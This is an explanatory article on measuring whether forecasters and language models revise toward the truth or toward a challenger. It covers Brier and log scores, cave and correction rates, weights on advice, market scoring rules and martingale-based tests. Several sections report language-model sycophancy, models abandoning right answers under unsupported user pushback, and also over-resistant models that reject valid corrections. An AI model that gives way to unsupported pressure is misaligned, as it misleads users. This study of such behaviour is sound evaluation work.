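# How to tell whether challenged forecasters and language models move toward the truth or toward the challenger

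## What counts as a good or a bad revision?

A probability forecast is an estimate of how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance that a government falls before the end of the year. Forecasters change their forecasts when news comes in and when somebody disagrees with them. A revision is the change from the earlier probability or answer to the later one. The challenger is whoever disputed the earlier one, whether another forecaster, a trader in a betting market, or the user of a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). Pushback is the challenger's disagreement, with or without reasons.

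Someone who revises after pushback may have learned something or may have just given way. Researchers who study language models call the second sycophancy, meaning that a model gives a user's view more weight than the support for that view warrants. The two are hard to tell apart, and most of the difficulty appears even with a single pair of numbers.

### Forecasts and their scores

A forecast can be scored only if someone can later settle the question. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, so a speaker who says it can't be proved wrong. Organisers therefore write questions with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, and after the deadline the question "resolves" as yes or no. A forecasting tournament puts many such questions to many people and compares their accuracy.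 Tetlock and colleagues describe one that ran from 2011 to 2013, sponsored by the US intelligence community. It had more than 200 questions, on topics such as the price of Brent crude oil and clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea.

A prediction market gets its probabilities from trading. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents means roughly a 70% chance.

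The tournament's official score came from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a scheme that would not encourage forecasters to engage in "hedging" or "playing the system". In its simplest form, the Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Brier added the squares for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2. Some studies still use the doubled scale, so readers need to know which version a study used to interpret its scores.

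Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting website Metaculus gives the example of a naive rule under which the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct outcome. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes 80% can expect 0.68 points on average if she says 80% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) but 0.80 if she says 100%, so she gains by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, her average penalty is 0.16 if she says 80% and 0.20 if she says 100%. Statisticians call a score proper if its expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports her true belief (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

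The log score is also proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. With the sign reversed, it is called log loss. The Brier and log scores differ most for extreme forecasts. A forecaster who is completely certain and wrong gets a Brier score of 1, while the log score becomes infinitely bad, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the public tournament Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses log scores.

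### One forecaster, one challenger

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance. A challenger says 70%, and the forecaster moves to 50%. Her Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.25 if the event happens and worsens from 0.09 to 0.25 if it doesn't. Her log score also improves if the event happens, from about −1.20 to −0.69, and worsens if it doesn't, from about −0.36 to −0.69.

She does the same thing in both cases, moving halfway towards the number she heard, and only the outcome decides whether the revision looks wise. Although the improvement of 0.24 is larger than the loss of 0.16, whether splitting the difference is a good habit depends on how likely the event was. On average, the move worsens her score by 0.04 if her original 30% was right and improves it by 0.12 if the challenger's 70% was right. It breaks even if the true probability was 40%, halfway between her original and revised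 forecasts.

So how the question resolved doesn't show why she moved. Perhaps the challenger mentioned a new opinion poll and she judged it worth 20 percentage points, or perhaps she dislikes disagreement and would have moved to 50% for anyone who said 70% with enough confidence. To find out which, we would have to watch her on other questions, with other challengers.

### Four results of a challenge

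Most tests of language models use questions with a right answer instead of asking for probabilities, which makes the possible results easier to list. The model answers, the user pushes back, and the model answers again.

| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | Right answer kept | Right answer abandoned |
| First answer wrong | Wrong answer kept | Wrong answer repaired |

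(With more than two options a model can also trade one wrong answer for another, which changes the reply and repairs nothing.)

A lot of research has looked only at the top row. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, observes that most work on sycophancy measures how often models abandon correct answers and rarely also reports how often they fix wrong ones. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls right-to-wrong changes "regressive" and wrong-to-right changes "progressive", but it also concentrates on the regressive rate.

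That is a reasonable choice if the only worry is users talking models out of the truth, but it is a poor measure of good revision, as an invented example shows. Three models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right, and then a user challenges every answer.

| Invented model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60 |
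| Moves selectively | 6 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 74 |
| Moves readily | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50 |

Anyone who counts only the right answers a model abandons will rank the immovable model first, with zero, even though it ends with 14 fewer right answers than the selective model. A developer who trains models to lower that count can succeed just by making them ignore users.

Counting every change as a sign of an open mind would rank the third model first, although it finishes with the fewest right answers. It changes 50 answers, while the selective model changes 26 and the immovable one changes none. Counting every change as a fault is also misleading. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes SycEval, an earlier benchmark (a standard test) that challenges models on mathematical and medical questions, for doing this. SycEval reports changes toward right and wrong answers separately but counts both in its overall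 sycophancy rate, so a model that corrects a mistake after a valid objection raises its own sycophancy score. The selective model would have a sycophancy rate of 26% by this measure.

The usual remedy is to report two rates. In Lee's terms, the cave rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong after pushback, and the correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right. The selective model has a cave rate of 10% and a correction rate of 50%.

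Rewarding a model only for resisting challenges can make it reject corrections too. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, built a test from trivia dialogues. In half of them, the challenger pushed a wrong answer on a model that had the right one, and in the other half, the challenger offered the right answer to a model that had a wrong one. They then trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, only to resist. It kept its right answers 65% of the time, up from 25%, which would have looked like a large success in a test with only misleading challengers. But it accepted corrections only 22% of the time, down from 66%, and its accuracy over both halves fell from about 45% to 44%.

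People can also be too stubborn. Tetlock and colleagues list both overreaction and underreaction to news as sources of error in their tournament, and they call underreaction the bigger problem.

### When the challenger is right

If the event happens, the forecaster's move from 30% to 50% brought her closer to both the truth and the challenger. No analysis of that 20-point change can determine how much of it was a response to the evidence and how much was a response to the challenger.

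If the challengers are always right, repeating the experiment doesn't show whether forecasters are moving toward the truth or toward the challenger. A study might pair each forecaster with a better-informed challenger on a thousand questions and find that those who moved further scored better, but a forecaster with no judgement could do best by copying the challenger. If the challengers are always wrong, the best strategy is to ignore them, which also takes no judgement. To test judgement, a study needs both right and wrong challengers, and the analyst has to keep the results for the two groups separate.

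Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested several small open models this way. The user asserted a wrong answer when the model had been right and the right answer when it had been wrong, without giving reasons in either case. Qwen2.5-3B followed the user to the right answer 77.8% of the time and to a wrong answer 43.5% of the time, so the first figure alone would overstate its willingness to learn.

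In another condition of the same experiment, the user said only that the model was wrong, without naming an alternative. The model then reached the right answer on just 12% of the questions it had missed, so most of the apparent learning in the 77.8% figure depended on the user supplying the answer. The gap between 77.8% and 43.5% still shows that the model did more than copy. It may have found the right answer more plausible once somebody named it, or it may have been less sure of its answers on the questions it had got wrong, but we can't tell which from these two rates.

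Pooling the two rates hides this. Gupta and colleagues call the share of replies that match the user's assertion, right or wrong, the "follow rate", and they warn that it can shift with the mix of questions alone. With the rates above, a model would have a follow rate of about 61% on a test where it starts out right on half the questions. If it started out right on nine in ten, the rate would be about 47%, and the same model would seem much less pliable.

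Some questions have no right answer to check the challenger against. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) handles these by having the user state opposite views in separate conversations. Llama-3-8B, another small open model, agreed 90% of the time with a user who said books are better than movies and disagreed about as often with a user who preferred movies, so it seems to have had a stable leaning towards books rather than to have been flattering the user. On cats and dogs, it tended to agree with whichever side the user took. Agreeing with both sides is a stronger sign of deference than agreeing with one, and a test that states only one side can't detect it.

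### Helpful and warranted revisions

Even with a fair mix of challengers, a revision can be good in two senses. It is helpful if it improves the score once the outcome is known, and harmful if it worsens the score. It is warranted if the evidence available at the time justified it, whatever the outcome.

Say Anna puts the chance of rain this evening at 20%. Her neighbour shows her a weather radar with a band of rain heading for the town, and she moves to 70%. The band breaks up and the evening stays dry. Her Brier score worsens from 0.04 to 0.49, so the revision was harmful, but she was right to make it. Now suppose the neighbour has no radar, only a feeling, and Anna still moves to 70%. It rains, and her score improves from 0.64 to 0.09, so the revision was helpful even though she had no good reason for it.

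Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a language model's revision should be judged by whether the challenge warranted it. Credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true, so judging a model by the outcome would hold it responsible for information it could not have used. This standard seems fair, but somebody has to decide how much support each challenge carried, and that is more open to dispute than an outcome such as whether it rained.

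*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) shows how much the choice of standard can matter. The researchers fix the correct reply to every question in advance. A user's unsupported insistence doesn't change the correct reply, but a passage that supports a different answer does, even though the passage is deliberately false. A model that keeps its true original answer despite the passage therefore counts as stubborn. Calling it stubborn would be absurd by the outcome standard but is defensible by the warrant standard, provided the model had no good reason to distrust the passage. A model that knows the subject well might have such a reason.

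Over many cases, the two standards give the same result, because luck averages out. If a radar picture like the one Anna saw really means rain seven times in ten, then moving from 20% to 70% whenever she sees one improves her Brier score by 0.25 on average, dry evenings included. If her neighbour's feelings carry no information and it rains on two such evenings in ten, making the same revision because of what he says worsens her score by 0.25 on average.

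## How is a revision scored once the outcome is known?

Anna's average gain of 0.25 from trusting the radar and her average loss of 0.25 from trusting her neighbour's feelings both come from one subtraction. Take the Brier score of the earlier probability and subtract the Brier score of the later one. If p is the earlier probability, r the revised one and y the outcome (1 or 0), then

gain = (p − y)² − (r − y)²

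A revision has a positive gain if it helped and a negative gain if it hurt. The forecaster who moved from 30% to 50% gains 0.24 if the event happens and loses 0.16 if it doesn't.

Higher log scores are better, so the gain is instead the later score minus the earlier one. This equals ln(r/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. For the same move, the gain is +0.51 if the event happens and −0.34 if it doesn't.

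### What an empty challenge costs

If her 30% was correct and the challenger told her nothing she didn't know, the move to 50% costs her 0.04 on average.

There is a general rule behind this number. If an event's true probability is q, a forecast of r has an average Brier score of (r − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is the uncertainty in the event itself. It is the same for every forecast, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another:

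average gain = (p − q)² − (r − q)²

If the earlier probability was already correct, then p = q and the average gain is −(r − p)². A needless move of size m therefore worsens the score by m² on average, whatever its direction. Moving from 30% to 10% worsens it by 0.04, the same as moving from 30% to 50%. Going all the way to the challenger's 70% worsens it by 0.16, while moving 5 points to be polite worsens it by only 0.0025.

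The m² rule follows from algebra on the Brier score and is a special case of published theory. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if no other report does as well on average as the true belief. Under any such rule, moving away from a correct probability worsens the score on average, by an amount that depends on the rule. Ovcharov, in *Proper scoring rules and Bregman divergence*, surveys the measures of distance between probabilities, called Bregman divergences, that proper scoring rules generate. For the Brier score the distance is the squared gap, while for the log score it grows quickly near 0% and 100%. A needless move from 30% to 50% worsens the log score by 0.08 on average and one from 21% to 1% worsens it by 0.46, although both moves worsen the Brier score by the same amount.

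These are averages, so it takes many questions to detect them. She would need about 84 independent questions before the expected Brier loss of 0.04 from moving to 50% was twice its standard error (the typical error in an average taken from a limited sample). If she habitually moved 5 points, she would need more than 1,300. A forecaster who moves slightly toward every challenger can therefore do so for years before the loss is detectable in her scores.

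### How far to move

Most challengers know something, so the useful question is usually how far to move. Call the challenger's probability c, and let w be the weight on the challenger, the share of the distance from p to c that the forecaster covers:

r = p + w(c − p)

A weight of 0 means she ignores the challenger, and 1 means she adopts the challenger's number. Now let q be the best available probability, the one she would reach if she used everything that she and the challenger know and made no mistakes. Her average gain is largest when r = q, so

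best w = (q − p)/(c − p)

She still gains, though less, as long as her revised probability is closer to q than her original one. If the best weight is positive, this holds for any weight above zero and below twice the best weight.

With p = 0.3, c = 0.7 and q = 0.4, the best weight is 0.25, which moves her forecast to 40% and improves her score by 0.01 on average. A weight of 0.5 moves her to 50%, which is as far above 40% as she began below it, so her average score doesn't change. If she adopts the challenger's 70%, her score worsens by 0.08 on average, so she would do better to ignore him, even though he was right that 30% was too low.

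The best weight can also be negative. If a well-informed advocate of 70% can offer only a weak argument for it, a forecaster at 30% has reason to go lower.

Nobody can look up q for a single question, but over many similar questions the outcomes can stand in for it. If forecasters said 30%, challengers said 70%, and the event happened in 40 cases out of 100, then the best weight for that group was 0.25. When the numbers vary from case to case, the single weight that would have given the best total Brier score is

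Σ(y − p)(c − p) / Σ(c − p)²

where Σ means a sum over all the cases. This is an ordinary least-squares fit. Like the formula for a single question, it follows from the definition of the Brier score and isn't an established test of forecasters. The established measure is psychologists' "weight of advice", which is w calculated from what people actually did. It describes how far they moved and doesn't say how far they should have.

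Weight of advice is also unreliable when the first estimate and the advice are close together, because it divides by the distance between them. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment on advice from language models, one participant first estimated 600, saw advice of 544, and then answered 4,480, which gives a weight of −69.3. The researchers dropped all weights above 5 or below −5. Alternatively, replacing y with r in the least-squares formula above gives one weight for the whole set of revisions, in which cases where the advice was close to the first estimate count for very little.

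### Estimates of quantities

If the two people are estimating a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, the best weight depends on how accurate each of them is. Assume that neither is biased, so that their errors average out to zero, and that their errors are independent. Let s² be the variance of the forecaster's errors (their average squared size) and t² the variance of the challenger's. If she puts weight w on his estimate, the variance of her final error is

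(1 − w)²s² + w²t²

Setting the derivative to zero gives a best weight on his estimate of s²/(s² + t²), which is her error variance as a share of the total. Two equally accurate people should each move halfway to the other's estimate. If her error variance is 3 and his is 1, she should move 75% of the way to his estimate, which reduces her error variance to 0.75, lower than either of theirs alone.

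The break-even weight is again twice the best one. For two equally accurate people it is 1, so copying the challenger is no worse than ignoring him, and every weight in between is better than both. This makes moderate deference quite safe. Suppose the forecaster with the error variance of 3 wrongly believes she is as accurate as her challenger and averages the two estimates. Her error variance still falls from 3 to 1, compared with 0.75 at the best weight.

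Averaging isn't always the right way to combine probabilities. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Together the two pieces justify about 84%, because the odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 49 to 9. Any average of 70% and 70% is 70%, and w is undefined because there is no distance between the two forecasts.

Independence is also a strong assumption. People who read the same newspapers tend to be wrong in the same direction. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, use a formula from Bates and Granger's 1969 work on combining forecasts. With ρ as the correlation between the two people's errors, and s and t as their standard deviations, the best weight on the challenger becomes

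(s² − ρst)/(s² + t² − 2ρst)

If a challenger's typical error is twice the forecaster's, the best weight on the challenger's estimate is 0.2 when their errors are independent, 0 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and −0.33 when the correlation is 0.8. A negative weight means moving away from the challenger's estimate. This can improve the forecast because, when errors are strongly correlated, both people have probably missed on the same side and the challenger has probably missed by more, so the forecaster's original estimate is likely to lie between the truth and the challenger's.

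Few people would trust such a number in practice. Radchenko and colleagues show that when two forecasts are highly correlated and about equally accurate, tiny errors in the inputs change the best weight greatly. The usual remedy is to set negative weights to zero. But in their test on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, the best lower limit was often not zero, and allowing slightly negative weights could improve on the usual remedy by more than 10%.

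If two people are equally accurate, the best weight on each person's estimate is one half, even when their errors are correlated. But correlation reduces the benefit of averaging, which halves the error variance if the errors are independent and cuts it by only a tenth if their correlation is 0.8.

### Paying people for the improvement

A forecaster can also be paid the gain from a revision. An ordinary prediction market needs someone to take the other side of each bet, which is a problem when few people trade on a question. A scoring rule works with a single forecaster, but it doesn't combine the forecasts of several. The economist Robin Hanson designed the market scoring rule to avoid both problems (Hanson, 2003, *Combinatorial Information Market Design*).

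The market shows one public probability, which anyone may change. When the question resolves, each person who changed it receives the score of their new probability minus the score of the one it replaced. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes this as each person being paid for their own report and agreeing to pay the previous person for theirs. The market can use either the log score or the quadratic score, which is the Brier score reversed so that higher is better. With the log score, a trader who moves the probability from 30% to 50% earns 0.51 if the event happens and loses 0.34 if it doesn't, multiplied by a stake that the sponsor chooses.

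With a stake of $100, she wins $51 if the event happens and loses $34 if it doesn't. This is equivalent to buying about 85 contracts, each paying $1 if the event happens, as the price rises from 30 to 50 cents. She pays about $34 in all, or 39.7 cents per contract, so she profits on average if the true probability is above 39.7%. Under the Brier score, the same move breaks even at almost the same probability, 40%.

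If 30% was correct and she knew nothing new, she can expect to lose about $8. The next trader can expect to win the same $8 by pushing the price back to 30%. Traders in such a market therefore lose money on average when they give in to a loud challenger, and make money when they correct someone else's mistake.

Hanson shows that the sponsor's total payment depends only on the first and last probabilities, however many people trade in between. Suppose the first trader moves the probability from 30% to 50%, a second moves it from 50% to 80%, and the event happens. The second trader earns $47, and the two together receive $98, the same amount one person would have earned for moving it from 30% to 80%. A sponsor who opens the market at 30%, and believes that probability, can expect to pay at most $61, even if the traders end up certain of the answer.

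This way of scoring revisions is attractive because each revision's gain or loss goes to the person who made it. But it doesn't show where the idea came from, so a trader who reads a good argument in somebody else's comment and acts on it first gets all the money.

### Late revisions in tournaments

The timing of a revision matters a great deal in most forecasting tournaments, though not under a market scoring rule. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023) explains that the site, Good Judgment Open, calculates a Brier score for every day, carries each forecast forward until the forecaster replaces it, and averages the daily scores. A revision therefore counts only for the days that remain. Suppose our forecaster puts 30% on a question that is open for 100 days, then moves to 50%, and the event happens. Moving after 10 days improves her average score for the question by 0.216, while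 moving after 90 days improves it by 0.024.

Metaculus also averages scores over time, down to the second. In its example, a 50% forecast scores zero and certainty in the right answer scores 100. A question stays open for five days and resolves yes. A forecaster joins on the second day with 40%, moves to 70% on the third and to 80% on the fifth. Her daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, an average of +27. The move to 70% raised her daily score by 81 points for three days, which added 49 points to her average, while the move to 80% raised it by another 19 points for one day and added fewer than 4.

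Metaculus chose to average scores over time to reward people for being right for as long as possible instead of "sneaking in with a prediction at the end" (*New scoring system*, 2016). It acknowledged in the same post that a last-minute prediction would now have very little impact, and said it was considering basing part of the score on the final forecast.

When a question resolves early, Metaculus gives forecasters a score of zero for the rest of the scheduled period. Otherwise they could game questions that can resolve early only as yes, such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. They would forecast nearly 100% at first and lower the forecast later. But the zeros also further reduce the score for a good revision made just before an early resolution.

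Weighting forecasts by how long they stand is sensible if the aim is to have good forecasts available throughout the life of a question, but it makes a tournament score a poor measure of how well someone responds to a challenge. A foolish concession barely lowers the score if the forecaster makes it in the last week or reverses it the next day. To judge the response itself, a researcher has to compare the accuracy of the forecasts just before and just after the revision, regardless of how long the new one stood.

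Another option is to score only the final forecast. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) did this in *Small steps to accuracy*, using data from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won the US intelligence community's tournament. To find out whether forecasters had moved too far or not far enough, they replayed each person's forecasts with every revision shrunk or stretched by up to 30%. In their illustration, an imaginary forecaster is asked whether Bashar al-Assad will cease to be president of Syria by May 2020. She starts at 25%, goes up to 45% and comes down to 9%. Stretching her moves by 30% would have taken her to 51% and then about 4%, and shrinking them by 30% would have taken her to 39% and then about 14%. Assad was still president in May 2020, so bigger moves would have scored better on this question. Averaged over thousands of real forecasts, the comparison shows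 whether a group's revisions were too small or too large, without requiring an estimate of q. However, the forecasters worked alone, so the study tests their response to news and not to a challenger.

### Separating the truth from the challenger

A positive average gain still doesn't show that a forecaster can tell a good challenge from a bad one. In an invented example, a forecaster starts at 30% on each of 200 questions, and a challenger says 70%. On half of them the challenger has real information, and the event happens 70% of the time. On the other half he is guessing, and it happens 30% of the time. The event therefore happens on 100 questions, where the challenger's number is closer to the outcome than hers, and doesn't happen on the other 100, where his is further away. Four forecasters would do as follows on these questions.

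| Invented forecaster | Average weight when the challenger proved closer | Average weight when he proved further away | Average Brier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always splits the difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.04 |
| Always copies the challenger | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies him only when he has information | 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.08 |

The forecaster who always splits the difference improves her scores without any judgement, because one half happens to be a suitable weight for this mix of challengers. With more guessers in the mix, her revisions would start to worsen her scores. The discerning forecaster in the last row has the same average weight and also improves, so neither measure tells the two apart. They differ in how much more weight they give to informed challengers than to guessers. That difference is zero for anyone who moves equally toward both, and 0.4 for the discerning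 forecaster, who moves further when the challenger knows something.

Even with perfect judgement, she doesn't reach a difference of 1, because informed challengers are wrong three times in ten here and guessers are right three times in ten. A difference of 0.4 is the most anyone could achieve on these questions without foreseeing the outcomes.

In real data, wrong challengers may make wilder claims, and the forecaster may simply give less weight to any number far from her own. It is therefore safest to compare cases with similar starting probabilities and similar gaps between forecaster and challenger. This comparison of weights is an adaptation for probabilities, not a standard published test. Gupta and colleagues apply the same idea to questions with a right answer, using separate follow rates for right and wrong users.

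Revisions to right-or-wrong answers can also be scored with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to people who receive advice from an AI system. The hit rate is how often people take correct advice when their own answer was wrong, and the false-alarm rate is how often they take wrong advice when their own answer was right. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 70%, with independent errors, then a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 30% give a final accuracy of about 71%. Never taking the advice gives 60% and always taking it gives 70%, so in this example someone who can't tell good advice from bad could get most of the improvement just by knowing that the AI is better on average.

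*To Rely or Not to Rely?* avoids that problem by giving good and bad advice equally often. Participants' average error was about 47%, no better with the advice than without it. The researchers compared this with an ideal team that always submits whichever of the two estimates is closer to the truth, and attribute the shortfall to people relying on bad advice or ignoring good advice. That standard is harsh, because nobody could have known every time which estimate was closer.

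## Can a revision be judged before the outcome is known?

Every score described so far depends on the outcome, and a question about the next decade can take a decade to resolve. But a rational forecaster's probabilities must be consistent over time in a particular way, so a researcher can sometimes find flaws in a set of revisions before the questions resolve.

### The martingale property

Suppose a forecaster says 30% today but expects that, on average, she will say 40% next week. She already has a reason to say 40%, so she should say it now. If she is rational, meaning that she revises by the laws of probability, her expected next probability equals her current one. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

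*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the martingale property to language models and takes it to mean that nobody should be able to predict the direction of a revision from the earlier probability alone. Strictly, the property only requires the average change to be zero. A forecaster may expect her forecast to fall slightly in most weeks, as long as an occasional large rise makes up for it.

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the property into a test that works even if the researcher doesn't know what news the forecaster received. The test compares movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in her probability p, with the fall in her uncertainty. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. They prove that a rational forecaster's expected movement over any period equals the expected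 fall in her uncertainty.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If she goes from p to r, her movement minus the fall in her uncertainty is

(r − p)² − [p(1 − p) − r(1 − r)] = (2p − 1)(p − r)

The forecaster knows p before she revises, so 2p − 1 is fixed. By the martingale property, p − r averages zero. The product (2p − 1)(p − r) therefore averages zero at every step, and so does its sum over many steps.

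In Augenblick and Rabin's example, a person watches two tosses of a fair coin and gives the probability that both will land heads. She starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50%, and the second toss takes her to 100% or 0%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so her expected movement is 3/16. Her uncertainty also falls by 3/16, from 1/4 × 3/4 to zero. If she learned both results at once, she would jump to 100% a quarter of the time and drop to 0% otherwise, and her expected movement would still be 3/16.

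Both quantities can be interpreted using the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster whose probability p is correct can expect a score of p(1 − p), so the fall in uncertainty is the fall in her expected score. A fully justified move of size m lowers her score by m² on average, as much as a needless one raises it. A forecaster who moves a lot without becoming more certain is therefore probably making moves that don't improve her score.

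It takes many forecasts to justify that "probably". Augenblick and Rabin imagine Abigail, whose probability of a Republican win in the next presidential election goes from 35% to 54%, then to 78% and then to 44%. Her movement is 0.21, while her uncertainty has risen slightly, from 0.23 to 0.25. But news sometimes reverses itself, so this proves little about whether she is rational. For a rational forecaster who starts at 50% and ends up certain, the expected movement is 0.25, but they can prove only that the chance of movement above about 2.07 is at most 5%. A single path with very little movement is never suspicious. If a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, a rational forecast of his chances rises slightly each day that he avoids one.

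### Too much trust and too little

The expression (2p − 1)(p − r) is positive whenever a forecast moves in the direction of 50%, so excess movement means that forecasts tend to move back towards 50%. An example adapted from Augenblick and Rabin shows that giving a challenger too much weight produces this tendency.

A forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and asks someone who is right four times in five whether it will happen. To revise her forecast, she uses Bayes' rule, the law of probability for updating a belief, and multiplies her odds by how much more likely his reply is if the event will happen than if it won't. Her odds are 1 to 4. If he says yes, she multiplies them by 4 and reaches 50%. If he says no, she divides them by 4 and reaches about 6%. He will say yes 32% of the time, so her next forecast averages 20%, matching her current one as it should.

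If she counts his word twice, her forecast moves to 80% or 1.5%, and the average is 27%. If she counts it at half strength, her forecast moves to 33% or 11%, and the average is 18%. Her forecast therefore moves too much when she trusts him too much, and too little when she trusts him too little.

People who forget part of what they knew before the latest news also move too much, and people who read new evidence as support for their existing view also move too little. The comparison can therefore show that something is wrong with a set of revisions, but not what caused it.

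### Forecasters, a baseball algorithm and a betting market

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 593,218 probabilities from 3,408 volunteers in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The forecasts covered 291 events between 2011 and 2014. The organisers had recruited the volunteers through scientific and professional societies, research centres and alumni associations, and paid them for taking part rather than for accuracy. Augenblick and Rabin added each outcome to the end of each person's forecasts because few people recorded 100% after an event had happened.

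The forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Random reporting errors would also inflate movement, but to explain the excess, they would need a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin find implausible. The excess also seems to be a personal trait. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of the year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

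This seems to conflict with the view of Tetlock and colleagues that underreaction is the bigger problem in such tournaments. Both could be true, because a forecaster who underreacts to real news can still move too much overall if she also changes her mind for no good reason.

The baseball website FanGraphs estimates each team's chance of winning after every play by looking up how often teams won from similar situations in the previous ten years or so. In one game in 2008, a single home run raised the San Diego Padres' chance from 26.8% to 59.6%. Over 11,753 games and more than 900,000 probabilities, the algorithm's probabilities moved about 7% less than its uncertainty fell. With so much data, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the game may have changed over the decade, or that the algorithm loses information because it ignores how the teams reached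 the current situation. They add that the algorithm is still well calibrated, meaning that teams it gives an 80% chance win about 80% of the time, so good calibration doesn't guarantee rational revision.

Their third dataset covered 286,257 sporting events between 2006 and 2014 on Betfair, a British betting exchange. They used prices from during the games and kept only the first trade in each minute, to remove high-frequency trading noise. Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 4.6%, and by only 1.2% once they also dropped trades smaller than 1% of the average size. These overall figures understate the errors in prices, which overreacted early on and underreacted later, so that the two errors nearly cancelled.

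Errors can also cancel out across kinds of evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) report that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones. A forecaster who did this would revise too much after weak objections and too little after strong ones, and a test that pooled her revisions might miss both errors.

The movement test also misses some errors no matter how much data is collected. It can't detect a mistaken revision that starts at 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero. A forecaster who went from 50% to 75% every time would pass unless someone also checked her later revisions. Someone who ignores every challenge also passes if she handles all her other information well, because her forecasts are indistinguishable from those of a person nobody challenged. Someone who reasons consistently from false beliefs can also pass until the outcomes are known.

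### Drift after a challenge

The martingale property also requires the average later change to be zero given everything the forecaster knows, including who challenged her and which way he pushed. Her forecasts therefore shouldn't drift predictably after a challenge, either back from the challenger or further towards him.

Suppose a group of forecasters say 30%, hear 70% from a challenger and move to 50%. If their average a month later is 42%, they have drifted back by 8 points, which suggests that they yielded too much. If it is 58%, they yielded too little. Where the numbers vary from case to case, the drift can be expressed as a weight on the challenger. With p as the original forecast, c as the challenger's, r as the revised forecast and s as the later one, it is

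Σ(s − r)(c − p) / Σ(c − p)²

In the example with 42%, this comes to −0.2. The forecasters gave the challenger a weight of 0.5 and should have given him about 0.3. If we replace s with the outcome y, the expression gives the gap between the weight they used and the weight that would have given the best Brier score. The drift test is therefore a version of the previous section's score that we can compute before the outcome is known.

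Judging revisions against later forecasts can also take far fewer questions than judging them against outcomes, because outcomes are 0 or 1 and scatter widely around any forecast. An average error of 8 points is twice its standard error with about 150 independent outcomes, but with only about 14 later forecasts if those typically scatter by 15 points.

This test follows from the martingale property, but nobody seems to have published a study that applies it to challenged probability forecasts. The closest studies either look for drift in forecasts that weren't challenged or look for the influence of other people using different methods.

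*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* examined about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting website and found that a community forecast that rose one day tended to fall the next. Random noise in the forecasts would produce this pattern even if nobody had given in to anyone. A study of challenges therefore needs to compare challenged forecasts with similar unchallenged ones and check whether the challenged ones reverse more often.

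Noise in forecasts can also be mistaken for deference. In *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, Clements (2018) examined tests for herding, which means giving other people's views undue weight. He showed that economic forecasters who ignore each other will appear to herd if their forecasts differ because of noise rather than private information. When he applied the tests to US surveys of inflation and growth forecasts from 1981 to 2013, he found little evidence of real herding. A revision after a challenge could be misread in the same way, because people are more likely to dispute an unusually high or low forecast, and such a forecast will often move back towards the others even without a challenge.

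Averaging across people before testing for drift can also mislead. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) used professional forecasters' revisions to predict their later errors, and found that individuals typically overreact to information while the consensus underreacts. A researcher who tracked only the group average might wrongly conclude that most forecasters underreact.

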